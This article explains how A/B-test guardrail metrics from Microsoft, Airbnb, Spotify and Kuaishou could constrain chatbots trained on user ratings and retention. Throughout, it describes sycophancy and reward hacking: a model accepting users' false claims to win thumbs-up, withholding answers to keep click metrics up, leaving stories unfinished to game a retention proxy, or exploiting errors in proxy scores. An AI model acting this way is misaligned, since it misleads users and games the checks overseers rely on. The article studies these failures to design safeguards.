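# Guardrail metrics from A/B testing as constraints on models trained on user feedback

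## What guardrail metrics are and how models learn from user feedback

A guardrail metric is a measure that must not get worse by more than a stated amount when a company changes a product, regardless of how the change affects the measure the company is trying to improve. Firms that run websites and apps use guardrail metrics to decide which changes to release. Some of these firms now also train chatbots on users' ratings, reactions and return visits, and they could apply the same limits during training.

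Suppose a company runs a chatbot and lets users give each reply a thumbs-up. A new version raises the thumbs-up rate from 10% to 13% of replies, but graders who read a sample of conversations find that it corrects 70% of users' factual mistakes, down from 80% for the old version. The company may prefer not to release the new version despite its higher ratings, and it has even less reason to train later versions further in the same direction.

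These figures are invented, but Naveed and Fain (2026) measured a similar conflict in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. They tested one language model with instructions to put accuracy ahead of agreement, to be mildly agreeable, or to be strongly agreeable, and with no such instructions. On a benchmark that repeatedly challenges the model's answers, the accuracy-first version ended with 81.9% of its answers right, compared with 59.6% for the uninstructed version and 8.7% for the strongly agreeable one. All four versions scored about the same on questions without such pressure. Yet when 200 people discussed policy topics with the chatbots, they gave the accuracy-first version a mean satisfaction score of 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the uninstructed version.

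The study supports the example only indirectly. Accuracy and ratings came from different tasks, the differences came from instructions rather than training, and the accuracy-first version may have scored lower because of its tone. Also, neither agreeable version scored significantly higher than the uninstructed one, which already showed a good deal of sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with or flattering users even when this makes its answers less accurate or harms their interests.

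### Metrics in an A/B test

The company in the example would normally compare its two versions in an A/B test, which assigns each user at random to one of them. The two groups are then alike apart from chance, so a difference in results too large for chance to explain is evidence that the change caused it. Companies often start with a small share of traffic. Microsoft's *Patterns of Trustworthy Experimentation* describes a rollout that begins at 1% and grows to 5% and then 10% while analysts look for harm.

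The target metric is the measure that the team wants to improve, here the thumbs-up rate. *A dirty dozen* (Colyer, 2017) quotes Microsoft researchers who described guardrail metrics as measures that do not clearly indicate success but "which we do not want to significantly harm". Their example is page load time on the search engine Bing and the news site MSN. Loading times have a long tail of very slow pages, so Microsoft's *STEDII Properties of a Good Metric* recommends tracking the 95th or 99th percentile instead of the average.

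Revenue is a common business guardrail. A menu redesign may have no financial goal, but it could unintentionally reduce advertising views or subscriptions, as Spotify's *What is a Guardrail Metric?* points out. Guardrails can also protect users' welfare. In *154*, an account of working at Meta, Shen imagines a chat app whose target is the number of daily active conversations, with a cap on the share of messages that users report as spam or harmful.

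Welfare is harder to measure than speed or revenue. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) proposes surveys that ask whether people regret their time on a platform or feel a loss of self-control, on the grounds that engagement alone does not show lasting value. Such surveys usually reach only a small share of users.

The correction rate in the chatbot example is a type of guardrail called a counter-metric. It should fall if the target metric is raised in the wrong way. Constable (2018), in *Every Critical Metric Needs a Counter Metric*, argues that every numerical goal needs at least one counter-metric. In one example, a sales chief has to meet high sales targets, so the sales staff oversell the product, and twelve months later many customers leave. The counter-metric there would have been customer losses. Page load time is not a counter-metric for a thumbs-up target,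 because a chatbot can flatter users as quickly as it can correct them.

A guardrail also needs a margin, the largest loss the company will accept. *Better Product Decisions with Guardrail Metrics* (Schultzberg) gives the example of a 1% margin on sales, where the team releases the change only with evidence that sales do not fall by more than 1%. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) writes this requirement as δ > −ε, where δ is the true effect of the change on the guardrail and ε is the margin. Companies can check this with a non-inferiority test, which passes only if the data rule out a loss larger than the margin. If the chatbot company sets a margin of two percentage points on its correction rate, the floor is 78%, and the new version's rate of 70% is well below it.

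A metric can work well as a guardrail even if it is a poor target. According to Microsoft, the number of days on which people use a mature product is very hard to raise in a short test but can easily fall. Teams would therefore rarely see progress if they used it as a target, but they could still use it to detect damage.

### Training a model on user feedback

An A/B test measures how users respond to a finished model, whereas training on user feedback changes the model based on what users do. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure at Meta in three steps.

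1. Developers choose a signal and collect it. It may be a thumbs-up, an emoji reaction, the tone of the user's next message, or whether the user continues the conversation or comes back the next day. Each reply in the data then carries a label, such as 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for none.
2. They fit a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would rate a response and supplies the score used in training. It is necessary because users cannot rate every reply that the chatbot tries out during training. The reward model reads a conversation and a possible reply, and estimates the probability of a thumbs-up.
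3. They change the chatbot so that its replies score higher. The chatbot writes several replies to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Many repetitions of this loop make up reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and reward.

In practice, developers combine several scores. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after the company withdrew an update to ChatGPT, lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer among the things the company considers. The choice of scores and their relative weights affects how the resulting model behaves.

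In the example, a user confidently states a wrong date. The reward model predicts a 15% chance of a thumbs-up for a reply that accepts the date and a 6% chance for one that corrects it. If this prediction is the only score, training makes acceptance more likely, and the score does not reflect the error. This is reward hacking, which means raising the measured score in ways its designers did not want, and it can happen without any intention on the model's part.

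A model trained on user feedback can go wrong in two ways. The reward model may overestimate how much users will like a certain kind of reply, in which case an A/B test will show that the thumbs-up rate has not risen as predicted. Or users may actually like a flawed kind of reply, in which case the A/B test will confirm the gain, and only a separate measure, such as the correction rate, can reveal the problem. The reward model may be little help here, since Han and colleagues found that theirs was poor at telling factual from non-factual responses.

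### Launch gates, weighted terms and training constraints

The company can apply its limit on lost corrections at three points. To see how the results differ, suppose training could produce either of two new versions. The last column adds the thumbs-up rate to 0.2 times the correction rate, both in percentage points.

| Version | Thumbs-up rate | Correction rate | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
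| Current | 10% | 80% | 26.0 |
| Agreeable | 13% | 70% | 27.0 |
| Moderate | 11% | 79% | 26.8 |

A launch gate is a check on a finished model before release. It can block the model but does not change how training works. If the company trains only for thumbs-up ratings, it gets the agreeable version, which fails the gate because it falls below 78%, and users keep the current model. The gate does not show the company how to reach the moderate version, so developers have to work out what went wrong and train again.

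Gates used in practice often leave some decisions to people. Alcain, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Neutral Is Not Free*, describe one at Meta for changes such as software migrations, which should leave users' behaviour as it was. The gate blocks a change if the expected loss on the metric exceeds 1%, sends it to reviewers if the loss is between 0.3% and 1%, and otherwise lets it through. The 1% threshold reproduced an expert committee's decisions on 17 past experiments, but the authors already knew those decisions when they chose it. When they left out one experiment at a time and predicted the committee's decision on it from the rest, the rule failed to block one of the three changes that the committee had blocked. *AgentX* (2026), a paper on automated improvement of recommender systems, describes a similar gate that blocks changes causing severe deterioration and sends moderate cases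 to human reviewers.

To use a weighted term, the company multiplies the guardrail by a fixed weight and adds it to the training score, as in the table's last column. Training now takes account of corrections, but a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh a drop in them. At a weight of 0.2, the agreeable version still scores highest. A weight of 0.5 would favour the moderate version, by 50.5 to 48. If training then produced a more flattering version with a thumbs-up rate of 18% and the same 70% correction rate, that version would score 53 and beat the moderate one at the same weight.

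A training constraint is a limit that the training algorithm must satisfy while it raises the target. The company sets the floor at 78%, and the algorithm searches for the version with the highest thumbs-up rate among those that meet it. Of the three versions in the table, that is the moderate one. The more flattering version is excluded however many thumbs-up it gets. One common method adjusts the weight during training, raising it while the model breaks the limit and lowering it while the model meets the limit.

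Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that fixed weights are often the wrong choice for non-negotiable requirements. A weight sets how much of one quantity to trade for another but doesn't set the final level of either, so developers have to search for a weight that gives the level they want. In one of their examples, finding a weight that removed half of a network's parameters took seven full training runs. They also argue that fixed weights weaken accountability, because lowering a weight looks like routine tuning, whereas lowering a stated floor visibly changes the requirement.

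Constraints may not suit every metric. If the company merely prefers a quantity to be high, a weight may suit it better. A model that meets a limit on its training data may also violate it on new data. Constraints leave less room for discretion than a launch gate, where a product team can look at a breach and decide that the gain was worth it. With a constraint, the team has to make that decision before training.

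### From a launch metric to a training signal

A guardrail metric from an A/B test is hard to use directly in training because it is an average over many users, while training scores single responses. A correction rate of 78%, for example, is measured across many replies, and replies to messages without mistakes don't affect it. Constrained reinforcement learning can set limits on averages, but the algorithm still has to work out which replies raised or lowered them. An average can also hide changes that offset each other, such as the chatbot correcting fewer mistakes about medicines and more about film trivia.

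It is also hard to tell which reply a rating refers to. A thumbs-up at the end of a long conversation may reflect the last reply, an earlier one or the user's mood. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on Meta's character chatbots, reports that users often leave an early clarifying question unrated and react to the concrete answer that follows it, so the reward model learns to score long answers above useful questions.

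Han and colleagues tested how well a reward model learns without side-by-side comparisons. They took a public set of paired responses, discarded one response from each pair, and trained the model on the individual labels that remained. Its accuracy at ranking responses fell by only 3%, which suggests that the lack of comparisons makes little difference. But each label in that data came from a judgment of a particular response, so the test did not measure how accurately a reward model ranks responses when a rating reflects something earlier in the conversation.

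Some guardrail metrics also take much longer to measure than a round of training takes to run. Microsoft notes that a test would have to run for several months before analysts could begin to compute an effect on the share of monthly active users. A round of reinforcement learning took Han and colleagues one to two days, but they measured retention by whether a user was still active 8 to 14 days after first using the chatbot, so the round ended before any retention data on the new model could arrive. Developers can substitute a quicker measure or a model that predicts the slow one, but the guardrail then depends on how well the substitute predicts the slow metric, and the chatbot may learn to exploit the substitute's errors just as it can exploit errors in the thumbs-up score.

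Guardrail measurements are also noisy, and noise can make a harmful change look safe. According to Alcain and colleagues, many companies pass a change if the confidence interval around its estimated effect includes zero. Suppose the chatbot company grades only a few conversations and estimates a loss of 3 points in the correction rate, with an interval from a loss of 8 to a gain of 2. The change passes because the interval includes zero, even though the data are compatible with a loss four times the margin. With enough data, the same rule could reject a loss of half a point that the company would accept.

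Their alternative multiplies the probability of harm by the average size of the harm if it occurs. If two tests both estimate no change in the correction rate, with standard errors of 2.5 and 0.25 points, the probability of harm is 50% in each, but the expected loss is about 1 point in the first and 0.1 in the second. Noisier data therefore make a change harder to approve under this rule.

Alcain and colleagues warn that teams that keep revising a product will eventually launch versions that passed the guardrails by luck. A training algorithm may make this mistake far more often than a product team could, because it adjusts the model thousands of times. If it uses a noisy estimate of the correction rate at each step, it may favour changes that only appear to leave that rate unchanged.

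Companies already rely on guardrail metrics to decide when to stop a release. The same metrics might also keep a model within limits while it is trained to increase its ratings, reactions or retention, but that may depend on which metric a company picks, how quickly the company can measure it and where in the process the limit applies.

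## How Airbnb and Spotify choose and test guardrails

Before enforcing a guardrail, a company must find a metric that reveals harm to users and decide how much evidence a team must provide. Microsoft has published detailed work on choosing metrics, much of it from Bing. Airbnb and Spotify have described how they test guardrails and what happens when a change fails.

### What makes a good guardrail

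A guardrail needs sensitivity, meaning that it moves when a change harms users. Sensitivity depends on how often product changes affect the metric and on how large an effect must be before a test can tell it from chance. Teams often check only the second. Microsoft's *Beyond Power Analysis* gives the example of Time in App, a leading metric for the workplace app Microsoft Teams. A one-week test on full traffic could detect a change of 0.3%, which the team thought was good enough. Analysts then looked at past experiments that had affected users' chats or calls and found that Time in App had moved significantly in almost none of them. The team replaced it with a version that caps very long times and takes the logarithm, so that a few very heavy users have less influence on the average.

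A team also needs to know whether a rise or a fall in a guardrail metric is bad. Suppose the team tracks the share of users who view two or three pages. A fall is good if those users now view four or more, and bad if they now view only one. Microsoft recommends tracking the share who view at least two pages, the share who view at least four, and so on, because a fall in any of these is always bad.

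The right direction for a metric to move is not always obvious. In *Measuring Metrics*, Dmitriev and Wu (2016) compared common search metrics with expert judgments of past Bing experiments. Changes that were good for users tended to reduce queries per user, because people who find what they want don't have to rephrase their search. Ad clicks also tended to fall when search results improved.

Finally, a guardrail should be hard to raise without a real benefit to users. A team can easily raise clicks on its own part of a search page by drawing them away from other parts, but raising clicks on the whole page is much harder. The correction rate from the chatbot example has a similar weakness. If the company counts only the user mistakes that the chatbot corrects, a chatbot that disputes everything will score very well. The company would also have to count how often the chatbot "corrects" true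 statements.

### Checking metrics against past experiments

Bing checks a candidate metric by computing it for past experiments with known outcomes. Analysts label each experiment as good or bad for users after reviewing it with its owner and a panel of specialists. The reviewers look at user studies and feedback as well as metrics, since labels based only on existing metrics would favour those metrics. They do not rely on whether Bing released the change, because some released changes have no effect on users and some good ideas are never released in the form first tested.

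Dmitriev and Wu then calculate a metric's label agreement, which is the share of all labelled experiments in which the metric moved significantly and in the direction that matches the label. A metric that rarely moves gets a low score even if its movements always match the labels. The click rate on web results scored highest among the simple metrics they discuss. Measures of how the search engine was operating moved often but matched the labels poorly.

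A small change in a metric's definition can make a large difference to how well it works. One Bing metric measured how long users took to click on a first result. Analysts changed it to the time until a "long click", after which the user stays away from the search engine for at least 30 seconds. Agreement with the labels tripled, and sensitivity almost doubled. In a couple of experiments, the two versions moved significantly in opposite directions, and the new version moved in the correct direction each time. Changing the 30 seconds to 15 or 60 made little difference to the metrics that used this threshold.

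The score has two drawbacks for choosing guardrails. First, it combines good and bad experiments, whereas a guardrail mainly needs to detect the bad ones. A chatbot company could instead collect, say, 20 past updates that experts judged harmful and count those in which the correction rate fell significantly. If it fell in 14, the guardrail would have detected 70% of the harmful updates. The company would also want to know how often the rate fell significantly in harmless updates.

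Second, the version of the score that Bing mostly uses does not penalise a metric for moving in the wrong direction. A metric that matches the label in 45 experiments out of 100 and contradicts it in 15 scores 45%, the same as one that matches it in 45 and never contradicts it. Dmitriev and Wu accept this because contradictions usually have known causes and other metrics alert the analyst. During training there may be no analyst to alert, so a company choosing a metric as a training constraint should give more weight to the experiments where it contradicted the label.

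The results also depend on which experiments are in the collection. Adding pictures to a page, for example, changes page load time a lot, while changing how the search engine ranks results hardly affects it. If a chatbot company had mostly tested new layouts, its past experiments would be weak evidence of how a guardrail responds to changes in the model. Bing's labelled collection over-represents unusual and informative experiments, so Dmitriev and Wu advise analysts to repeat their checks on a random sample of recent ones.

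### Short-term proxies for retention

Because retention takes so long to measure directly, Microsoft suggests using the number of active days or sessions per user as a proxy for the share of people who use a product each month. A team can measure either in an ordinary test.

Even these proxies may not be sensitive enough. Sessions per user had the lowest label agreement of the metrics Dmitriev and Wu compared. They explain that people's need for web search is roughly constant, so visits to Bing rise only if users switch from another search engine, and few switch during a short test. Such a metric may still work as a guardrail if it falls easily, but the Bing scores do not show how it performed on harmful experiments alone.

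More recent work automates the search for proxies. *Powerful A/B-Testing Metrics and Where to Find Them* (2024) describes a system at the short-video platforms ShareChat and Moj that uses hundreds of past experiments to find metrics with high statistical power, meaning a high probability of detecting a real effect. *Learning Metrics that Maximise Power for Accelerated A/B-Tests* (2024) constructs new metrics from short-term signals, because long-term goals such as retention are so slow and insensitive that companies run long experiments and still miss real effects.

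According to the second paper, a metric can become more sensitive on average without detecting more effects. Suppose analysts count a result as significant if its test statistic exceeds 1.96, and an existing metric gives 3.0 in one experiment and 1.5 in another. A new metric that gives 6.0 and 1.4 has a much higher average but still detects only one of the two effects. The paper proposes choosing the metric that would have produced the lowest p-values in past experiments. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the change had no effect. The p-value for a statistic of 3.0 is already close to zero, so raising the statistic to 6.0 barely lowers it, and the method gains more from raising the statistic in experiments whose results are still unclear.

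Proxies chosen this way have been validated only on ordinary product changes, and a training algorithm may exploit their errors. If a chatbot company uses days active in the first week as a proxy for retention, training may produce a model that brings users back during that week, for example by ending each conversation with an unfinished story, without making them more likely to stay for a year. The company would still need occasional long tests to check whether changes in the proxy still predict changes in retention.

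### Airbnb's three guardrails

At Airbnb, separate teams work on goals such as revenue, customer satisfaction and fraud detection, and a change that helps one team may harm another's metrics. The company checks for this with three guardrails, according to InfoQ's *Airbnb* (2021), which reports on an article co-written by Airbnb data scientist Tatiana Xifara.

- The impact guardrail flags a change if a metric falls by more than a set percentage, t.
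- The power guardrail requires enough data. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the estimate, must be below a set fraction of t, such as 0.8. A team therefore cannot avoid the guardrails by stopping a test early.
- The third guardrail flags any statistically significant fall, however small. It is useful for metrics such as revenue, where even a tiny loss can be expensive.

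The fraction in the power guardrail determines how often the impact guardrail gives the wrong result. If t is 1% and the standard error is 0.8%, a harmless change has an 11% chance of showing a loss above 1% and being flagged, while a change that actually lowers the metric by 2% has an 11% chance of not being flagged. If Airbnb reduced the standard error to 0.5%, both probabilities would fall to about 2%, but each test would need roughly two and a half times as many users.

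Airbnb can also set a higher t for experiments that cover fewer users, so that these experiments do not take much longer than others. This makes sense if the feature will only ever affect those users. But if Airbnb later releases the feature to everyone, any percentage loss it tolerated in the small test will apply to all its users.

When a change trips a guardrail, the affected teams and other stakeholders examine the results. InfoQ reports that the system flags about 25 experiments a month and that Airbnb eventually stops about five of them. Automatic blocking would have stopped all 25. The figures do not show whether the other 20 were false alarms or real losses that the reviewers accepted for a larger gain, or how many harmful changes the guardrails failed to flag.

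### Spotify's decision rule

Spotify sets a rule in advance for which combination of results justifies a release. Schultzberg and colleagues divide metrics into four types and illustrate them with an experiment intended to increase music listening.

| Type of metric | Requirement for release | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Success | At least one improves significantly | Minutes of music played |
| Guardrail | The data rule out a loss larger than the margin on every one | Minutes of podcasts played |
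| Deterioration | None gets significantly worse | Share of users with a crash |
| Quality | No test shows a fault in the experiment | Numbers of users assigned to each version |

Spotify requires every experiment to include global guardrails, such as app stability, and local ones for the feature under test, and its platform enforces them automatically. Spotify uses "success metric" for what other companies call a target metric. When the success metric is music listening, podcast minutes serve as a counter-metric, because music listening could rise by displacing podcasts.

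The guardrail and deterioration tests differ in what happens when the data are unclear. A deterioration test lets a change through unless there is evidence of harm. A guardrail uses a non-inferiority test, which starts from the assumption that the change has caused a loss as large as the margin, and passes the change only if the data are hard to reconcile with that assumption. Analysts can carry it out by calculating the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval:

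lower bound = estimated effect − 1.645 × standard error

The change passes if this bound is above the negative of the margin. If the margin is 1% and an experiment estimates a loss of 0.3%, the result depends on the standard error. Spotify also applies the deterioration test to every guardrail metric, so the last column shows whether the loss is statistically significant.

| Standard error | Lower bound | Non-inferiority test | Deterioration test |
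|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | −1.1% | Fails | Passes |
| 0.3% | −0.8% | Passes | Passes |
| 0.1% | −0.5% | Passes | Fails |

In the first row, the team has too little data to rule out a loss above 1%. This does not show that the change is harmful, and it might pass if the test ran longer. Spotify requires stronger evidence of safety than Airbnb does. Assuming a t of 1% and a fraction of 0.8, Airbnb's impact and power guardrails would let the same change through, because the estimated loss is small and the standard error is below 0.8%.

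Under Spotify's rule, the result in the last row counts against release even though the loss is almost certainly within the margin, because the loss is also almost certainly real. The margin allows for uncertainty about a loss, but not for a loss that the company has clearly detected. In contrast, a training constraint with a floor one percentage point below the current level would let the algorithm lose the full point if that raised the target metric. A company that copies its margins from A/B tests into training may therefore allow a larger loss than it intended.

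### How much data the tests need

A common rule for planning an A/B test gives the number of users needed in each group:

n = 16 × variance / difference²

The difference is the smallest effect the test should detect. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded, where 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, 0.84 to 80% power, and the 2 reflects the chance variation in both groups. Because the difference is squared, a company that halves its margin needs four times as many users.

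The chatbot company's guardrail has a correction rate of 80% and a margin of two percentage points. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome is the rate multiplied by one minus the rate, here 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The rule gives 16 × 0.16 / 0.02², or 6,400 graded conversations per group, if each comes from a different user. A margin of one point would require 25,600. Only conversations in which the user makes a factual mistake count, so if one in 20 contains a mistake, the company must look through about 128,000 conversations per group to find the 6,400 needed for the two-point margin.

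Companies can reduce these numbers by choosing less variable metrics, and Microsoft recommends those whose standard deviation is small relative to their mean. Companies can also leave out users whom a change could not have affected. When Bing first tested an answer box for weather searches, analysts saw no significant effect because most users in the test never searched for the weather. To exclude such users, Microsoft records which users of the old version would have seen the new feature, so that analysts can compare them with the users who did see it.

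Adding guardrails raises the requirement further, because a change has to pass all of them. For a guardrail, 80% power means that a change with no effect passes the test 80% of the time. Such a change would pass five independent guardrails only 33% of the time (0.8⁵), and ten only 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). A company that added that many guardrails without collecting more data would block most of its harmless changes.

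Schultzberg and colleagues correct for this by giving each test more power. If β is the acceptable probability of wrongly blocking a harmless change and there are G guardrails, each test needs power of 1 − β/G. With ten guardrails and a β of 20%, that is 98%. Each test then fails a harmless change at most 2% of the time, so the probability that at least one of the ten does so is at most 10 × 2% = 20%, whether or not the metrics are correlated. Raising the power of a one-sided test from 80% to 98% takes about 2.2 times as much data.

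The significance level of the guardrail tests needs no such correction. A change that harms one guardrail by the full margin can be released only if that guardrail's test wrongly passes it, which happens at most 5% of the time, and adding more guardrails cannot raise that chance. Success metrics are different because a significant improvement in one is enough. A change with no effect, tested on ten independent success metrics at the 5% level, would have a 40% chance of appearing to improve at least one, so Spotify applies a stricter level to each.

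Applying this standard of proof to every training update would require thousands of graded conversations each time and would reject many harmless updates. Using rough estimates instead would lose the test's protection against noise.

### AgentX and its tiered vetoes

Some companies could simplify the decision by combining their metrics into one score. Schultzberg and colleagues point out that a good combined score takes long research and broad agreement within a company, may not suit a large company with several kinds of business, and can be hard for teams to interpret. *AgentX* describes a recommender system that does use a combined score, at the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou. Software agents based on language models propose changes to the recommendations, write the code and judge the A/B tests. In three weeks they produced 374 ideas, of which 100 reached a live test and 10 qualified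 for full release.

Each part of the business, such as live streaming or e-commerce, has its own guardrails and shares a few stability metrics with the others. The system scores each change by weighting several business objectives, so a gain on one can make up for a loss on another, and a fall in one guardrail does not automatically block the change. The score is similar to a weighted term, except that severe deterioration still blocks a change and moderate deterioration sends it to a reviewer, who can make an exception if the benefit is large enough. The system monitors some metrics without acting on them.

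Kuaishou adopted this design partly to avoid rejecting good changes because of noise. Spotify has the same problem when an experiment has many guardrails, and deals with it by collecting more data. Kuaishou instead relaxes the requirement and relies on reviewers to catch what the score misses. At Kuaishou, a person also has to create each A/B test, and the agent that launches experiments needs a person's explicit permission to start a gradual rollout.

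In AgentX, unlike an ordinary launch gate, a failed test influences what the agents try next. In one case, the agents ranked videos higher if people tended to share, save or replay them after watching. Watch time rose by only 0.021%, which was not statistically significant, and usage by people aged 18 to 30 fell by 0.032%. The evaluating agent concluded that the change had probably also promoted low-quality videos designed to provoke such reactions. In the second version, these signals counted only above a threshold, and their weight depended on how active the user was. Watch time rose by 0.071%, and the user-experience guardrails remained stable.

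The system also stores the reasons for each failure. If a change aimed at infrequent users has damaged a retention guardrail, the agents treat similar ideas as risky. The guardrails therefore help steer the search towards acceptable changes, as a training constraint would, but the agents learn from complete A/B tests, while a training algorithm has to use much quicker and rougher measurements. A complete test can still mislead the agents. The movements in the first test were tiny, so they may have redesigned the feature partly in response to chance.

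### Replacing the reviewer with a training algorithm

Human review of guardrail alarms is already hard to sustain at large companies. Kohavi et al. (2026), in *Power Analysis Is Essential*, note that Microsoft runs 100,000 A/B tests a year. Even if none of them affected a given guardrail, testing each one for harm at the 5% level would raise about 5,000 false alarms. Training involves thousands of small updates to a single model, so nobody can review each one.

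A training constraint moves part of the reviewer's work earlier, when no team is waiting to release a promising change and the company may weigh accuracy against ratings more carefully. Reviewers who approve exceptions one at a time can also let small losses add up.

Reviewers also investigate why a guardrail moved, which is harder to automate. Microsoft tested a change to how its Edge browser stores some data. The change should have made no difference to users, but an important engagement metric fell, with a p-value of 0.01, and no other metric explained the fall. In such cases, analysts can check whether the two groups of users already differed before the experiment began. A training algorithm would normally treat the fall as an effect of the change and steer the model away from that change, even if the fall was due to chance.

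A reviewer may also realise that a guardrail does not suit a particular change. One web search metric counts a search as successful if the user clicks on a result and stays there for more than 30 seconds. The metric falls if the search engine starts to display the answer at the top of the page, because satisfied users no longer need to click. Dmitriev and Wu cite this as a case where the metric gets worse while the product gets better. A reviewer who understands the feature could approve the change, but a model trained to keep the metric above a floor could learn to withhold answers, which would keep people clicking. Similarly, a limit on how far messages per user may fall could make a chatbot less likely to solve problems in one reply.

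A change can pass its guardrails even when evidence needed for the decision is missing. Shekhar and Howard (2026), in *Decision Support for Marketplace Policies under Incomplete Evidence*, studied a rule for setting minimum prices in online advertising auctions. When they applied it to records of past auctions, revenue per auction rose by 47.7% and the rule passed its guardrails. A process that relied on those guardrails would have launched it. Their fuller procedure recommended a live test first, because the records could not show how advertisers would change their bids in response to higher prices. Training a chatbot on stored conversations raises a similar problem, since users may respond differently once its behaviour changes. The constraints would not detect that difference, because they cover only what the company has measured.

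A company could keep some human review by pausing training when a constraint becomes hard to satisfy. If the training method adjusts the weight on a guardrail, a weight that stays high would indicate that the guardrail conflicts with the target metric. Staff could then examine the model's replies and decide whether to continue. But the weight would stay low if the model had learned to satisfy the guardrail without providing the benefit the guardrail was meant to measure, so staff would have to examine replies even when every constraint appeared to be met.

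## How guardrails fail in product teams: Bing and Facebook

A guardrail can fail before anyone trains a model against it. Product teams choose the metrics, design the tests and benefit when a change is released, so they can pass a guardrail while harming what it was meant to protect, often without intending to. Microsoft has published many such cases, and journalists have described others from Facebook's internal documents.

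### The Bing bug

Bing's executives had two main long-term goals, a larger share of all web searches and more revenue per search. During one experiment, a bug gave users very poor search results. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. Users had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more ads because the ads looked better next to the poor results. A company that judged the experiment by these two metrics alone would have released the bug.

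To find a better target, the authors split the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The number of users cannot be the target in an A/B test, because the company decides how many users to put in each group. Queries per session are ambiguous, since they may rise because users are struggling or fall because users gave up. That leaves sessions per user, which should rise if people are satisfied enough to come back.

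Suppose 100 users each make 10 visits a month with two queries per visit, for a total of 2,000 queries. A bug that raises queries per visit to 2.2 increases the total to 2,200. If frustrated users later cut back to eight visits a month, the total falls to 1,760, but a short test that ended before then would show only the increase.

Something similar happened when Bing deliberately made its results worse in an experiment. Users worked harder to refine their queries, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a paper by specialists from 15 online platforms and several universities, cites the experiment. The result supports using sessions per user as a guardrail, but it also shows why that guardrail can be weak in a short test. If users lose confidence gradually, a team that sees no fall in sessions after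 two weeks cannot conclude that users are content.

Kohavi and colleagues also advise against using revenue per user as a target without constraints. They recommend that teams try to raise revenue without harming guardrails such as sessions per user. Kohavi's later book, also called *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, describes a Bing change that met this standard. A new layout for ad titles raised revenue by 12%, which set off an automatic alert for suspiciously high revenue. The team could not have told this change from the bug by revenue alone, but the gain turned out to be real, and the key measures of user experience did not fall significantly.

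### Misleading metrics at Microsoft

The Microsoft paper that Colyer quotes, *A Dirty Dozen*, describes twelve ways in which analysts misread metrics. Several of them affect guardrails directly.

In one experiment on the MSN home page, links opened in a new browser tab instead of the same one. Average page load time, a standard guardrail, rose by 8.32%, although the change was a single line of code. Users of the old version returned to the home page with the back button, which reloaded it quickly from the browser's memory. Users of the new version still had the home page open in its old tab and didn't need to reload it. The new version therefore had 7.8% fewer home page loads, and the average rose because the missing loads were mostly fast. The change had not slowed the page, but a team that trusted the guardrail would have rejected it.

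Ratios can mislead even when the groups are comparable. When MSN moved a group of links from near the bottom of its home page to a higher position, clicks on them rose by 74%, but the number of times they appeared on users' screens rose by 200%, so their click rate fell by about 40%. For example, 10 clicks from 100 displays would become about 17 from 300, and the rate would fall from 10% to 5.8%. Revenue rose, and the click rate for the whole page stayed flat. Microsoft recommends reporting the numerator and denominator of every ratio separately.

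The chatbot company's correction rate is also a ratio, so it could rise even as the model corrects fewer mistakes. Suppose users make 1,000 factual mistakes in a sample of conversations and the old model corrects 800 of them. A new model steers conversations away from contested subjects, so users make only 500 mistakes, most of them easy to spot, and it corrects 425. The correction rate has risen from 80% to 85%, but the number of corrections has almost halved. The company would need to track both numbers, and would still have to decide whether users made fewer mistakes because they were better informed or because the model avoided contested subjects.

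An average can also hide a breached guardrail. Bing tested a new system for choosing and placing ads, meant to raise revenue without showing more of them. Revenue rose by 2.3%, and the number of ads per page fell by 0.6%. But the fall came entirely from pages that users reloaded with the back button, where ads per page dropped by 2.3%. On the pages that users saw first, which mattered more, ads per page rose by 0.3%. The analysts concluded that the change had missed its goal of keeping the number of ads the same.

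### Passing a guardrail without meeting its purpose

A team can run too small a test. In one MSN experiment, page views per user rose by 0.5%, which was not statistically significant. The test could reliably detect only changes of 7.8% or more, although the company would normally consider a change of 0.5% important. With that little data, a real loss of 4% would have had only about a 30% chance of being statistically significant. If the company releases changes unless there is significant evidence of harm, a small test makes release more likely. Spotify's non-inferiority tests remove this advantage of running a small test.

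A team can also set a generous margin. Schultzberg and colleagues note that experimenters are free to choose the margin and often find the choice difficult. They recommend the additional deterioration test partly to protect against margins that are larger than necessary. But a harmful change can still pass both tests if the margin is large and the experiment is small. With a margin of 5% and a standard error of 1.5%, an estimated loss of 2% passes the non-inferiority test and is too uncertain to count as a significant deterioration.

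A team can also make a harmful change more likely to pass a guardrail by choosing when the test ends. *A Dirty Dozen* reports that experiment owners often stop a test as soon as the result looks good, or extend it when the result disappoints. If a change harms a guardrail by exactly the margin, a single non-inferiority test would wrongly pass it 5% of the time. If the team checks halfway through and again at the end, and accepts a pass at either point, the chance rises to about 8%. More checks would raise it further. A team can avoid this by fixing the end date in advance or by using a stricter threshold that accounts for repeated checks.

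Teams can choose a convenient group of users in much the same way. A team that divides users into 20 independent groups has a 64% chance of finding at least one significant effect at the 5% level even if the change did nothing. Dividing users can also produce effects that don't exist in the whole population. In one Bing experiment, sessions per user rose both among people who saw extra links under a search result and among people who didn't, yet there was no significant change overall, because the new version had moved some users from one group to the other. Suppose two users see the links and have 10 and 6 sessions, and two don't and have 4 and 2. The group averages are 8 and 3. If the user with 6 sessions stops seeing the links, the averages rise to 10 and 4, although nobody has had more sessions.

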